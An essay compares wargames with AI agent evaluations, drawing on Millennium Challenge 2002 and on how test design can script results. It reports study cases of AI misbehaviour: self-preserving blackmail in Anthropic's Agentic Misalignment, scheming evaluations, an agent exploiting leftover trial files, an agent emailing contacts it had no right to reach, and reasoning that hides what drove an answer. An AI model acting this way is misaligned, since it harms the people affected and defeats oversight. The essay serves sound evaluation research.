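# Keeping AI agent evaluations honest: lessons from wargaming

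## How wargames and agent evaluations work, and how either can be scripted

A wargame is a simulated conflict whose course depends on the decisions of players on opposing sides. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and to look for weak points in a plan before an enemy finds them. Evaluating AI agents is a much newer practice. An agent here is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. An evaluation puts the agent in a simulated or isolated environment to see what it does.

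In both wargames and agent evaluations, someone builds an artificial situation, a decision-maker acts inside it, someone judges what the actions achieved, and a report goes to a person who will use it. At each of these points, the builders can settle the result in advance, even without noticing. Wargamers have written about this problem for decades, and testers of AI agents have begun to borrow from their work.

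### What happens in a wargame

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study for the US naval research centre CNA, takes its definition of a wargame from Peter Perla's 1990 book *The Art of Wargaming*. A wargame is a model or simulation of warfare that uses no actual military forces, and whose events affect, and depend on, "the decisions made by players representing the opposing sides". So a computer simulation that repeats the same battle without anyone making decisions is not a wargame. Neither is a seminar, though Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College complains, in an essay reprinted in the study, that organisations keep calling a "Bunch of Guys Sitting Around a Table" a wargame when people only talk and no military event occurs.

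A wargame's sponsor is the person or body that commissions the game and will use its result. By convention, Blue is the side of the sponsor and its allies, Red is the opposing side, Green covers neutrals, and White is the control cell, the staff who run the game.

Suppose a navy wants to know whether it could get a convoy through a narrow strait. The scenario sets out the political situation, the forces and each side's goals. Blue's players send escorts ahead. Red's players, in another room, lay mines and hold their aircraft back. In a step called adjudication, the control cell decides what both sides' orders achieved, using tables, a computer model or its own judgement. The cell then tells each side roughly what a commander in that position would learn, and both sides decide again. After the last turn, analysts try to reconstruct why the players chose as they did.

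Wargamers call a game free play when each side may choose any action that its role and resources allow and nobody has fixed the outcome beforehand. Red often has less freedom. Either its own players or the control cell may run it.

Perla listed six elements of any wargame and added analysis for professional ones. The CNA group widened the list to ten, so as to have somewhere to put every fault they could remember:

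- objectives
- scenario
- database (the forces, their capabilities and the physical conditions, mostly as numbers)
- models (tables or formulas that stand in for combat, supply and so on)
- rules and procedures
- infrastructure (rooms, networks, general software)
- participants, meaning players, controllers and observers
- analysis
- culture and environment
- audience

The group deliberately left the sponsor out of the participants because it thought problems with sponsors belonged under objectives and audience. It warns designers that a sponsor may have objectives that nobody can state openly "for political reasons."

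NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* separates learning games, in which players gain experience by making decisions, from analytic games, in which the sponsor gains information from the players' decisions. An instructor who wants students to practise a retreat can fairly script the game so that they lose. But if somebody later cites that game as evidence that the position was indefensible, the scripting becomes a flaw. Even an honest analytic game gives limited evidence. The handbook says wargames do not validate anything by themselves, and Weuve and colleagues count the sentence "game validated the concept" among the failures of analysis.

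### What happens in an agent evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines most of the basic terms. A task is a single test with set inputs and criteria for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript records everything the agent wrote and did during the trial, while the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

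The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and instructions. Anthropic points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and the harness together. The environment is the simulated world, including its data, tools and often people. In a test of a customer-service agent, a second AI model usually plays the customer, who might ask for a refund and get angry. The agent looks up the policy, checks the customer's identity and issues or refuses the refund. A grader then scores the trial. The grader may be a few lines of code that inspect the database, a human reader, or an AI judge, a model that grades another model's behaviour.

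Some evaluations test what an agent can do, and others test what it tends to do. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) define a capability as the ability to perform an act and a propensity as the tendency to attempt it. A model can have one without the other. It might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing the right commands, or it might know them and never use them unless told to. Evaluators have mostly measured capabilities, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes, but that has begun to change. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the European Union's AI Code of Practice suggests considering propensities, and they have released test materials for 28 of them, from risk aversion to the habit of answering without the necessary information.

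Capability tests and propensity tests need different conditions. In its tests of hacking ability, the UK government's AI Security Institute has routinely allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, because it wants to find the most a model can do. A capability tester can also order the agent to do what is being tested. Such an order would undermine a propensity test, because the tester would learn little about what the agent would do unasked. A propensity test also needs to give the agent at least two courses of action that it could really take.

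### How the parts correspond

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) matches eleven wargaming practices to faults in AI evaluation, most of which involve the judge. The other parts of a wargame also correspond to parts of an evaluation.

| Wargame | Agent evaluation |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Developer, customer or public institute that commissions the test |
| Objectives | The skill or tendency to measure |
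| Scenario | The task and its background story |
| Database and models | The environment: data, tools, simulated people |
| Rules and infrastructure | The harness, with its permissions and limits |
| Players | The model under test, and any testers working against it |
| Control cell | Engineers and software that run the trial and may step in |
| Adjudicator | The grader: code, a person or an AI judge |
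| Analysis | Reading transcripts and interpreting scores |

The harness fits the comparison with wargames least well, because part of it resembles a commander's staff and radios, which belong to the player, and part resembles the control cell.

The model under test can play either Blue or Red. The customer-service agent plays Blue, and the sponsor wants to know whether it copes. In other tests the sponsor suspects the agent itself and wants to know whether it will do harm if it is free to, so the model plays Red. People who attack or provoke a model to expose its faults are also Red, as are the automated auditors that Anthropic uses to put models through long adversarial conversations. One test can therefore have two Reds, the tester and the model under test.

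A restriction makes the agent look better or worse than it is, depending on what it limits. If the designers limit what a tester can try, the model looks robust. If they put the model in Red's role, it looks well behaved when they leave it no means of doing harm, and dangerous when they leave it no other way to reach its goal.

### Scripted results

A wargame or an evaluation is scripted when its design largely settles the result before the players or the agent act, whether or not anyone intended that. One symptom, according to Weuve and colleagues, is that "playing to win" breaks the game. A comfortable result is one that the sponsor prefers and that the design made likely regardless of how the agent would really behave, so a good score on a test the agent could have failed doesn't count.

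Scripting can make a test result less informative. Suppose 95 of 100 safe agents would pass a safety test, but so would 90 of 100 unsafe agents. A sponsor who initially thought an agent equally likely to be safe or unsafe should, after it passes, put the chance that it is safe at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. The report that the agent passed would be true, but the sponsor would have learned almost nothing about whether the agent is safe.

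Weuve and colleagues judge restrictions by whether the game's objectives require them. A game can leave out diplomacy, even if diplomats would normally act first, when its sponsor wants to examine military options. A scenario that drops realistic choices without such a reason is artificially constrained.

Sometimes people rig a game deliberately. Rubel describes sponsors who do the planning and assessment beforehand, in controlled conditions, then invite chosen participants to discuss the results and call the discussion a wargame. He thought this probably could not be stopped while large procurement budgets and careers depend on the outcome. The best-known accusation of rigging concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large American exercise.

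Practical compromises are more common, and they are nothing to be ashamed of. Rubel observes that a chess game lasts until it is finished, but US Defense Department games run for a set number of days. When time runs short, the director skips ahead by assuming decisions that the players never made. From then on, the umpires are partly making up the story, which Rubel had hardly ever seen acknowledged in a game report. Agent evaluators face the same pressure from computing costs, so they cap how much computation an agent may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute found that raising the cap changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve, and even how fast the field appears to advance. A cap is a reasonable way to save money, but a low score under a tight cap is partly a result of the budget.

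The third case is the constraint that nobody has noticed. In a game for war college students, Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. After some digging, the staff discovered that the computer model gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. The rule dated from before night-vision goggles and had survived every update. Anthropic reports something very similar. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks with random elements that made exact reproduction impossible, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the key read 96.124991. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. (The harness and the grading changed together, so the two figures do not show how much each contributed.)

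The CORE-Bench faults made a capable agent look weak, and a developer has good reason to track down such an error in a test of its product. In a test for dangerous skills, the same error would have produced a reassuringly low score, and people might not have looked as hard for the cause.

### Scripted toward alarm

Designers can also tilt a test the other way. The main example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, in which 16 models from several developers played an email agent at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the agent reads that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon with a model that has opposite goals. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 samples.

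The researchers had tried to make blackmail look like the only option that would protect the model's goals. Emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic disclosed this and explained that steering misbehaviour into one category made it easier to count and compare across models. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, told Transformer for *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team closed off options until the harmful one was optimal. He added that the model could always have accepted being replaced.

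The results partly support him. With the same prompt, GPT-4o blackmailed in 15% of samples, Qwen3-235B in 9%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none, so the scenario alone did not determine what every model did. In a control version with neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, no model misbehaved. The study is decent evidence that some models of that time would choose harm over failure when they had no other option. The 96% rate is very little evidence of how often an agent in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone, because ordinary offices offer other options, and Anthropic itself found that models preferred ethical ones when they had them. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, has argued that the team put the stress-testing "front-and-centre" and should not necessarily take the blame for misreadings.

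An evaluation can produce a false alarm even when its scenario doesn't push the model to misbehave. The post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a search for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI's o1 seemed to show by far the strongest signal in the project, but a scoring error caused it. The scoring program read an empty file on the agent's first turn, before the agent had written anything, and recorded a covert violation that no later behaviour could erase. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives, and the signal fell to zero once the researchers corrected the program.

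The same project also nearly missed how often Claude Opus 4.6 responded to a harmful plan. The model responded in all 60 runs, mostly by objecting openly in its report, but a detector for covert acts flagged only 12% of them. The detector had counted covert acts correctly, but its count was misread as a measure of whether the model responded to the plan at all.

### Where the comparison stops

Wargames have human players, and much of what wargamers know is about how people behave, such as that bored officers make mischief and junior officers won't take risks while an admiral is watching. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a category error to treat games with only AI players as wargaming, because such games produce data about language models and none about human judgement. That isn't a problem for an agent evaluation, since the sponsor wants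 to learn about the language model. But it does mean that an agent evaluation is not a wargame, and that lessons about human players may not apply to agents.

Human players also know that they are in a game, while a tester usually hopes that the agent doesn't know it is being tested. Wargaming has no close counterpart to what researchers call evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested.

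Agent evaluations are easier to repeat than wargames. A wargame is expensive, a sponsor often plays it only once or twice, and the NATO Allied Command Transformation handbook lists "not reproducible" among the method's limitations. Evaluators can reset an environment and run an agent thousands of times from the same start, provided that nothing leaks between trials. (Anthropic caught Claude gaining an advantage on some tasks by reading the file history left by earlier trials.) If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, a single run will miss it 99 times in 100, whereas 300 independent runs have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Repetition also allows proper control conditions, as in the blackmail study. It does not help with a scripted design, because every run contains the same fault, as when the empty file misled the scoring program hundreds of times.

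Wargamers can question the players afterwards. Stephen Downes-Martin of the Naval War College said that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads. Evaluators can often read a model's written reasoning in the transcript instead, but Summerfield and colleagues report that researchers dispute how far such reasoning reflects what produced the answer. In one experiment, models often switched to an answer suggested by a hint, but their reasoning mentioned the hint only 20 to 30% of the time.

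The wargaming literature is mostly practitioners' experience, and Weuve and colleagues say their own approach is not, strictly speaking, scientific. Epstein also acknowledges that applying wargaming practices to the grading of AI work is so far "an argument and not a result". His experiment covered rulings in an AI-refereed exercise with pre-written player moves and left most of the eleven practices untested. One untested practice, which Epstein added to those from the wargaming sources, is to check that an agent could have taken another path before reporting that it "chose" the one it took.

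## Millennium Challenge 2002: how a free exercise became a scripted one

Millennium Challenge 2002 was the largest joint experiment the American armed forces had ever held. It ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, took two years to prepare, cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 service members at 17 simulation sites and nine sites with live forces. Congress ordered it, and the now-defunct Joint Forces Command ran it. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. He gave up command after six days and accused the organisers of scripting the result.

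The most detailed account of how that happened is Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report dated 12 August and written before the exercise was over. It goes through the limits on Red one at a time. For most of them, it gives the control cell's reason and rates how much the limit would affect what anyone could conclude. Nate Jones requested the report in 2013 while working at the National Security Archive, and the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after reviews by five agencies (National Security Archive, 2024). The report is one side's account, but it quotes the control cell's messages with dates and times.

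### What the command wanted to test

The command had an idea called rapid decisive operations. Myers (2002), in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, describes the hypothesis as an analyst at the command understood it. A joint headquarters would use an "operational net assessment", a large analysis of the enemy as a political, economic and military system, to predict how the enemy would react to pressure. It would then plan "effects-based operations", choosing actions for their effect on the enemy's will and ability to resist, with less emphasis on wearing down enemy forces. These tools were supposed to help the American force of 2007 quickly defeat "a determined 2007 enemy".

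The test needed a determined enemy, so the scenario supplied a rogue general who held the south of a Gulf state, some disputed islands and a stock of chemical weapons. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which is based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved, reports that Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell and Red had 90. The control cell, led by the retired general Gary Luck, could intervene both to keep the play fair and to make sure every concept was tested in the time available, but within days it could not do both.

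The planning documents were already biased in the concept's favor. The command's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, but did not include rejection. However, General William Kernan, the head of the command, said beforehand that he expected some of the things under test to fail, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, a military news report.

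Van Riper had reason to be suspicious after playing Red in the command's previous large game, Unified Vision 2001. According to Zenko, the control cell told him at a crucial moment that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. Blue's commander had never known where they were, but the control cell assumed that future American sensors would have found them. The command then told Congress that the game had corroborated effects-based operations. Van Riper complained that this was untrue, and somebody promised him that the next year's game would be "a free play and honest exercise". On the eve of Millennium Challenge, Kernan made the same promise in public, telling reporters that "this is free play" and that Red could win.

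### Limits at the start

Play began with Blue's forces already in the Gulf. Red had planned to contest their arrival during the 17 days between the last preparatory event and the start of play, by laying mines and firing missiles at American ships from unidentified merchant vessels. The control cell refused because Blue could not revise its orders during that interval, and it wanted the exercise to open with those orders unchanged. A carrier group, an amphibious group, minesweepers and advance army and air force units therefore started in position without having met resistance.

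The control cell also declared the hours from nine at night to nine in the morning "non-experimental". Red could not begin any significant attack then, because Blue's supporting cells and the operators who moved units in the computer had too few people to work around the clock. The control cell rewrote the night rules on 28 July and again early on 29 July. The 29 July message, which covered land forces, read "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may." Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, but that does not match this message. The command later conceded in its final report that the changes had potentially given Blue an advantage.

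A shortage of people also limited what Red could do politically. Van Riper wanted to blur the relationship between the rogue general and the country's ruler so that Blue would not know whom it was dealing with. For the first two days, the control cell kept him from doing this because it had too few civilian agency officials to play out the consequences.

The exercise held the two sides' arsenals to different standards. Red had to document every weapon it wanted, while Blue had equipment that was still years away, including an airborne laser. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors during the exercise than it could have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

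### The strike and the ship count

Blue issued eight demands with a deadline of 10 a.m. on 27 July. Van Riper expected Blue to attack at that hour. He had tried twice to open talks and failed, and the United States had recently announced a real-world policy of pre-emption. On 26 July he rehearsed his own attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft, and Blue did not react. When a second amphibious group came through the straits early the next morning, he decided to strike first.

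Red fired missiles from ground launchers, from commercial ships and from aircraft flying low in radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Van Riper told Zenko that the whole attack took "five, maybe ten minutes".

Sources differ on the losses. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. The Guardian reported 16, according to a passage that a reader posted under Fabius Maximus' blog post *Recommended reading* (2008). OODA Loop, citing the newsletter Inside the Pentagon, gives 16 as the size of the fleet that Red attacked. Some of the disagreement may come from what people counted, since Van Riper's table distinguishes ships destroyed from ships put out of action.

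His report is more useful for explaining how the number of ships lost changed. The computer models recorded which missiles hit which ships. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare, who had commanded a unit that teaches damage control, then judged the damage. His list of losses included four amphibious ships. The staff later found that they had connected the models in a way that prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down anything Red launched from the air. The officer then removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the most favorable correction for Blue that the fault could justify. This took one ship, the cruiser Antietam, off the list.

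The control cell ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. It recorded vessels that the officer had judged destroyed or out of action as fully operational, or as damaged but still moving. According to Van Riper, the control cell had reached its ruling by working backward from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. This is the famous refloating, and he says the control cell treated air and land losses the same way for the rest of the exercise.

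The naval officer changed his estimate because he had learned something about how the attack would have gone, whereas the control cell chose its figure because the scheduled events required a fleet. This was a workable way to resume play, but the figure did not reflect how well the fleet had defended itself.

### Red's orders change hands

Until this point, Van Riper still made Red's decisions. On the morning of 29 July he gave his guidance for the day, then discovered that his chief of staff, George Utter, was giving Red's staff different instructions. Utter was a full-time employee of Joint Forces Command who normally worked for Brigadier General Jim Smith, the exercise director, and the instructions came from Smith. Van Riper described this in an Army Times interview, which Fabius Maximus reproduces.

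The stated reason was that Blue had "not set conditions" for landing troops by force. Real paratroopers, marines and aircraft were about to carry out those landings, and the simulation had to match them. At 4:10 that afternoon the control cell sent Red's operators a two-phase plan. In the first phase, Red's air defences would switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If that failed to clear the way, the second phase was to turn the defences off. Someone had written "this may be overkill" beside the entry for 24 coastal missile launchers, all lit up for Blue to find. According to a message that evening, staff were "aligning numbers on the objectives" to set the ratio of forces.

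Zenko adds that the control cell forbade Red to fire on the troop transports, even with its surviving air defences. Van Riper went to Kernan, who told him he was playing out of character. Van Riper then told his people to follow the chief of staff's orders, stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser.

Van Riper had also announced on 29 July that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused to allow it because it did not fit the personality written for the Red general. Van Riper objected that the command's own profile of the character clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons in that case. Utter asked again on 1 August and got a different reason, that Blue would need to respond with methods too highly classified for the exercise. Two days later Blue's senior adviser took control of the location of Red's chemical weapons.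 In September Kernan gave a third reason, that contaminated landing zones would have forced real troops to wait when there was no time for it. All three reasons could be true, but a reader of the final result would want to know which one decided the matter.

On 5 August Blue's planners found they could not gather enough force to take all four disputed islands. The control cell told Red to script the surrender of two of them, so that Blue would need to plan and carry out an attack on only the other two.

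The Red general's death was also scripted. Once Blue was clearly hunting him, Red began entering his position in the simulation on 1 August, but Blue's simulated sensors could not find him. From 5 August a daily script set his location, until a special operations raid killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

### How much each restriction mattered

Van Riper called his ratings subjective. They measure how much each restriction damaged the ability to assess the command's concepts, not whether it was fair to Red.

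| Restriction | Van Riper's rating of its effect |
|---|---|
| Blue deploys into the Gulf unopposed | Moderate |
| No major Red attacks at night | Significant |
| Night rules rewritten on 28 and 29 July | Minimal |
| Red held back from its political strategy for two days | Significant |
| Red refused permission to shoot down an airliner and a tanker supporting Blue | Moderate to significant |
| Control takes over Red's orders, including its air defences | Very significant |
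| Chemical weapons refused | Significant |
| Two islands scripted to surrender | Moderate alone; very significant with the other scripting |
| Red general's location and death scripted | Very significant |

Despite his grievance, he took some care to distinguish minor problems from serious ones. He said it was a minor problem that the simulated news media lacked independent reporters and that Blue's roads and power supply were poorly modelled. He thought the rewritten night rules had mostly wasted his staff's time, but he also said nobody should use the results of night fighting to judge the concepts. He said nobody should draw any conclusions about Blue's missile defences.

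The ratings are highest where Red had no choices left. When the control cell held Red back at night, Red could still surprise Blue by day. After 29 July, in Van Riper's words, Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive enemy", and he found it "difficult to see" how any scripted event could serve to assess the concepts.

### The organisers' case

Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, answered the criticism at a press briefing on 17 September. The organisers' case is stronger in the Department of Defense transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), than in most retellings.

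Their main argument was that time was short. Congress had required live forces as well as simulation, but the C-17 transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, and the whole event had to fit into about 17 days. Troops and aircraft were also needed for the war in Afghanistan. The headquarters meant to lead Blue had already been diverted to the war, and its replacement had less than two weeks' notice. Kernan said that commanders in a real campaign would wait until conditions were right or look for another landing site, but the exercise had neither the time nor the training grounds to do so.

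Kernan also argued that the sinking was partly an accident of the simulation. Real amphibious ships had to stay in fixed lanes off the American coast because of commercial shipping. The software moved the simulated fleet to match, which put it close to Red's shore, although the navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. "Didn't even think about it," Kernan said. The staff had also switched off some of the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they were firing at civilian traffic. Zenko writes that Red's missiles overwhelmed the fleet's defences, but on Kernan's account some of those defences weren't working. The naval officer's correction for air-launched missiles fixes only one modelling fault and leaves the ships close to shore. The strike is therefore weak evidence of how a real carrier group would have fared.

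Kernan thought that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise and had cut himself off from information about the live forces' timetable. The second claim fits Van Riper's own report, which describes removing every link to the control cell's data so that Red would know only what it should. This was good practice, but it meant that he saw the control cell's decisions without knowing the pressures behind them. Kernan conceded that, from Red's position, "an awful lot of what he had to say was valid."

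Kernan's deputy, Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, was blunter. In a reply quoted in *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), he says that in an event of this size "certain things are scripted", because the organisers could never bring it all together otherwise. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the refloating by saying that a force killed on the first day could either sit idle for 13 days or be revived and provide 13 more days of experiment.

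Zenko does not defend the command, but he considers the popular story misleading because it is mostly Van Riper's account. He thinks the exercise was bound to fall short because of Congress's demands, confusion over objectives and unclear lines of authority. He also describes Van Riper as a prominent sceptic of the ideas being tested, who set out to expose their flaws by winning. Bell, who had lost the fleet, told Zenko that Van Riper did exactly what a Red commander should, and that everybody learned from it.

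An anonymous commenter under the Fabius Maximus post made a nastier charge, that Van Riper cheated by inventing boats and missiles that Red did not have. The commenter offered no documents when the blogger asked for them, and neither Kernan nor Cash made any such claim on 17 September.

### Restarting the game and validating the concepts

The organisers were right to refloat the ships. Thousands of real troops were waiting to take part, and stopping on the fourth day would have left them unused. The restart did not erase the lessons of the strike, as long as the report recorded them. Blue used those lessons to fend off later attacks, so the second attempt was still a contest for a short while.

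Scripting the landings is defensible on the same grounds. If paratroopers are going to jump on a certain night, somebody has to clear the simulated missiles from their path. The claims that the command made afterwards matter more than whether the event was an experiment or an exercise, because Kernan himself said that organisers interfere in both.

When Van Riper's complaint reached the press in August, officials emphasised that the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts, according to Zenko. The magazine of AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that the concepts had been "tested and validated". Nextgov's *Assessing the challenge* (2002) reports that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs expected the exercise to affect doctrine, training policy and organisation as nothing before had done. In its final report, U.S. Joint Forces Command called the event "the most extensive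 and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

Zenko quotes the same report's admission that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". The scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory" and prepared the way for the exercise's closing phase. The 752-page report took years to reach the public, but Van Riper had written much the same in August, adding that the outcome had been fixed by 31 July.

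Once the outcome was fixed, Blue would have won whether or not its concepts were sound, so its victory is not evidence for them. The hypothesis concerned a determined enemy, and Blue did not face one in the second half of the exercise.

One episode shows how a scripted event can end up being cited as evidence. At a review on 1 August, Bell described a planned special operations raid as a sign that the operational net assessment worked. But Van Riper reports that the information behind the plan had come straight from the control cell, and that staff later "reversed-engineered" the operation to tie it to the assessment's database. On 17 September Cash described to reporters what seems to have been the same operation. He said the assessment had led a commander to send a small special operations team instead of a large conventional force, and that the commander had emphasized this at a review.

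The evidence from the freer part of the exercise pointed the other way. Cash said that the operational net assessment was supposed to let Blue "see all, know all", and that it had obviously failed before the strike. He could watch both sides, and he saw Red preparing while Blue's staff had no idea, although Bell had sensed it from talking with other commanders. This finding holds up better than the ship count, because the staff's failure to expect an attack doesn't depend much on how far from the shore the ships were. (Cash did allow that faults in the models might have contributed.)

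Other results did not depend on Red. The command had built a system that let Bell plan from a C-17 in flight, and Kernan reported that Bell stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders and lost contact for only about 15 minutes. What the control cell did to Red's missiles does not cast doubt on that result. Van Riper concluded that the command could present the event only as a training exercise, but this is compatible with such results, since he noted that Red had not been able to observe the technical initiatives.

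By September Kernan was claiming less than the command had in August. He said that only two of the four main concepts were going forward as "sort of certified", and that effects-based operations and the operational net assessment both needed more work. Those two most needed testing against a thinking enemy. A retired colonel who liked the command's theories had told the Army Times, in a passage that Slate repeats, that he objected to the suggestion that "we've validated them, and now it's time to pay for them."

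The exercise's design made this confusion likely. A member of the Red team later co-wrote War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, and its first rule is never to mix a seminar wargame, an experiment and a real-world exercise, because nobody can properly analyse so many variables. Kernan told reporters that he would prefer to test many such concepts in simulation alone, where the staff can stop, adjust something and run it again without wasting the troops' time. Evaluators of AI agents usually work in simulation already, so they have less excuse for combining a demonstration and a test in the same run.

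## Test environments that leave the agent no way to fail

Most of the limits on Red in Millennium Challenge came from orders, which Van Riper could object to. But the staff had mistakenly connected the computer models in a way that stopped Blue's missiles from hitting anything Red launched from the air, and they found out only after the strike.

An agent evaluation can contain the same kind of accident. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent will leak customer records, but the records never loaded into the test system. The agent has nothing to leak, so the result is "no violations", the same as for an agent that found the records and left them alone.

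The catalogue of wargame faults by Weuve and colleagues covers several accidents of this sort, including artificially constrained scenarios and the use of a model for a purpose its builders never intended. In the study's example of such misuse, somebody writes a simple calculation of air combat to supply inputs for a game about logistics. It works well enough there because air combat is a side issue. Somebody else then borrows it for a game about air combat, where it may be far too crude.

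Blue's air commanders helped expose the forgotten rule about night flying in the Rand Strategic Assessment System. The rule was a reasonable assumption when somebody first wrote it, and Rubel thinks it survived because people habitually reuse code. He hated to think what people might have decided over the years based on the program's results. The commanders could complain because they knew roughly what their aircraft could do at night. An agent that has just arrived in a fictional company has much less to check a wrong answer against.

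### Missing tools and missing data

The simplest way to make an agent harmless in a test is to leave out the tool it would need to do harm. Testers have a fair chance of noticing a missing tool, because the list of tools is short and somebody wrote it, but missing data are harder to spot.

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) tested an agent in an isolated sandbox that imitated a small Hong Kong asset management firm with 415 records in its contact database. The agent had to email a quarterly update to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. A manager then sent up to six messages complaining that the update had reached too few people. None of the messages told or permitted the agent to break a rule. Voroshilov wanted to see whether the agent would start writing to people it had no right to contact, which can be a crime under Hong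 Kong law.

During the pilot, the database stored its records in the order a script had created them, with the most compliant contacts first. When an agent dropped a requirement from its search, which was the behavior the study was looking for, it got back only the first fifty records, and the forbidden contacts were not among them. No automatic test flagged the problem. Voroshilov found it by auditing the sandbox for ways it "might be protecting the agent".

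The agent sent improper emails once the forbidden records were within its reach. In the pilot sandbox, the count of such emails would have been zero whatever the agent tried to do. When the instructions spelled out who could receive the email, the agent wrote to people outside that group in two of 15 runs according to the paper's abstract, or four according to its results table. When the instructions said only that the agent helped with client communications and reporting, it wrote to ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. In the worst run, it emailed 220 people when only 14 were eligible.

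The contents of the database also affected which rule the agent broke. In one version, dropping the professional-investor requirement raised the number of possible recipients from 14 to 94, and by Voroshilov's account the agent dropped that requirement and kept the consent requirement. In another version, doing so raised the number only from 8 to 19, while dropping the consent requirement raised it to 140, and the agent dropped the consent requirement in all 15 runs. A tester who had used only the first database might have concluded that the agent respects consent.

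Making a failure impossible is a good idea in a system that people use. Voroshilov then tested a set of controls, including one that refuses any search outside the permitted audience. With all of them on, the agent contacted nobody improperly in 15 runs. That result is evidence about the controls but hardly about the agent, which could not have done otherwise. Voroshilov also has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance, which is a reason to want somebody else to repeat this test.

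In a further set of runs, Voroshilov left the agent free to search, kept its instructions vague and checked each email just before it went out. The agent again contacted nobody improperly, but it attempted to do so two to 12 times per run. A tester who counts only completed violations would give both set-ups the same score. Counting attempts distinguishes them, and takes little extra work when the environment already logs every action.

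Missing or faulty tools can also make an agent look less capable than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which adding a missing tool raised performance by more than 10%, and others in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. In a test of dangerous skills, such faults make the agent look safer than it is, as the errors in CORE-Bench would have done if it had tested such skills.

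### Faults that return plausible answers

Voroshilov found four faults in the sandbox, including the unreachable contacts, and in all four the agent received a reply that looked normal.

When the agent phrased a search in a way the software did not recognise, the software returned an empty list, as if nobody matched, instead of an error message. When the agent misspelled a field name, the software ignored the filter and returned the entire database, so the agent could believe it had narrowed the search when it had not. Every request for a client's portfolio returned the same believable figures, which left the agent no way to catch its own mistakes.

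These faults do not all favour the agent. An empty list keeps any agent, good or bad, from emailing anyone. With the ignored filter, an agent that meant to obey the rules could email hundreds of people it thought it had excluded. Voroshilov threw out six pilot runs because of the faults and discarded another 45.

Rubel saw human players go wrong for a similar reason. In one large game, linked simulations fed a shared electronic map. One symbol sometimes stood for several enemy units, and nobody had told the players. The umpires also fell behind, so units Blue had destroyed stayed on the map even though text messages reported them gone. Blue's commanders noticed the mismatch and decided not to trust the map at all. They were responding sensibly to a defect in the game, but an analyst could easily have concluded that commanders distrust shared maps.

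Agents are not good at noticing such mismatches. In *OCCUBENCH*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted faults in simulated professional tasks, from customs processing to emergency triage. Without faults, nine agents completed 67.5% of the tasks on average. The average fell to 62.6% with open errors, such as timeouts, and to 53.4% with silent ones, such as missing fields or a list cut short after one or two items. Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate fell by about 18 points with silent faults but only three with open ones.

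The researchers made each of these faults temporary, so an agent that suspected something was wrong could have fixed it by asking again. The faults in Voroshilov's pilot were permanent, so even a suspicious agent would have got the same fifty people however many times it repeated its search. Testers therefore can't count on the agent to find faults in the environment.

### Limits on time and steps

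A test may end before some slow-developing failures appear. Rubel calls games that run for a fixed number of days "closed" games. When the director of such a game skips ahead to save time, the players have to decide what to do next in a situation they did not create, and an analyst can't later explain that situation by the players' decisions alone.

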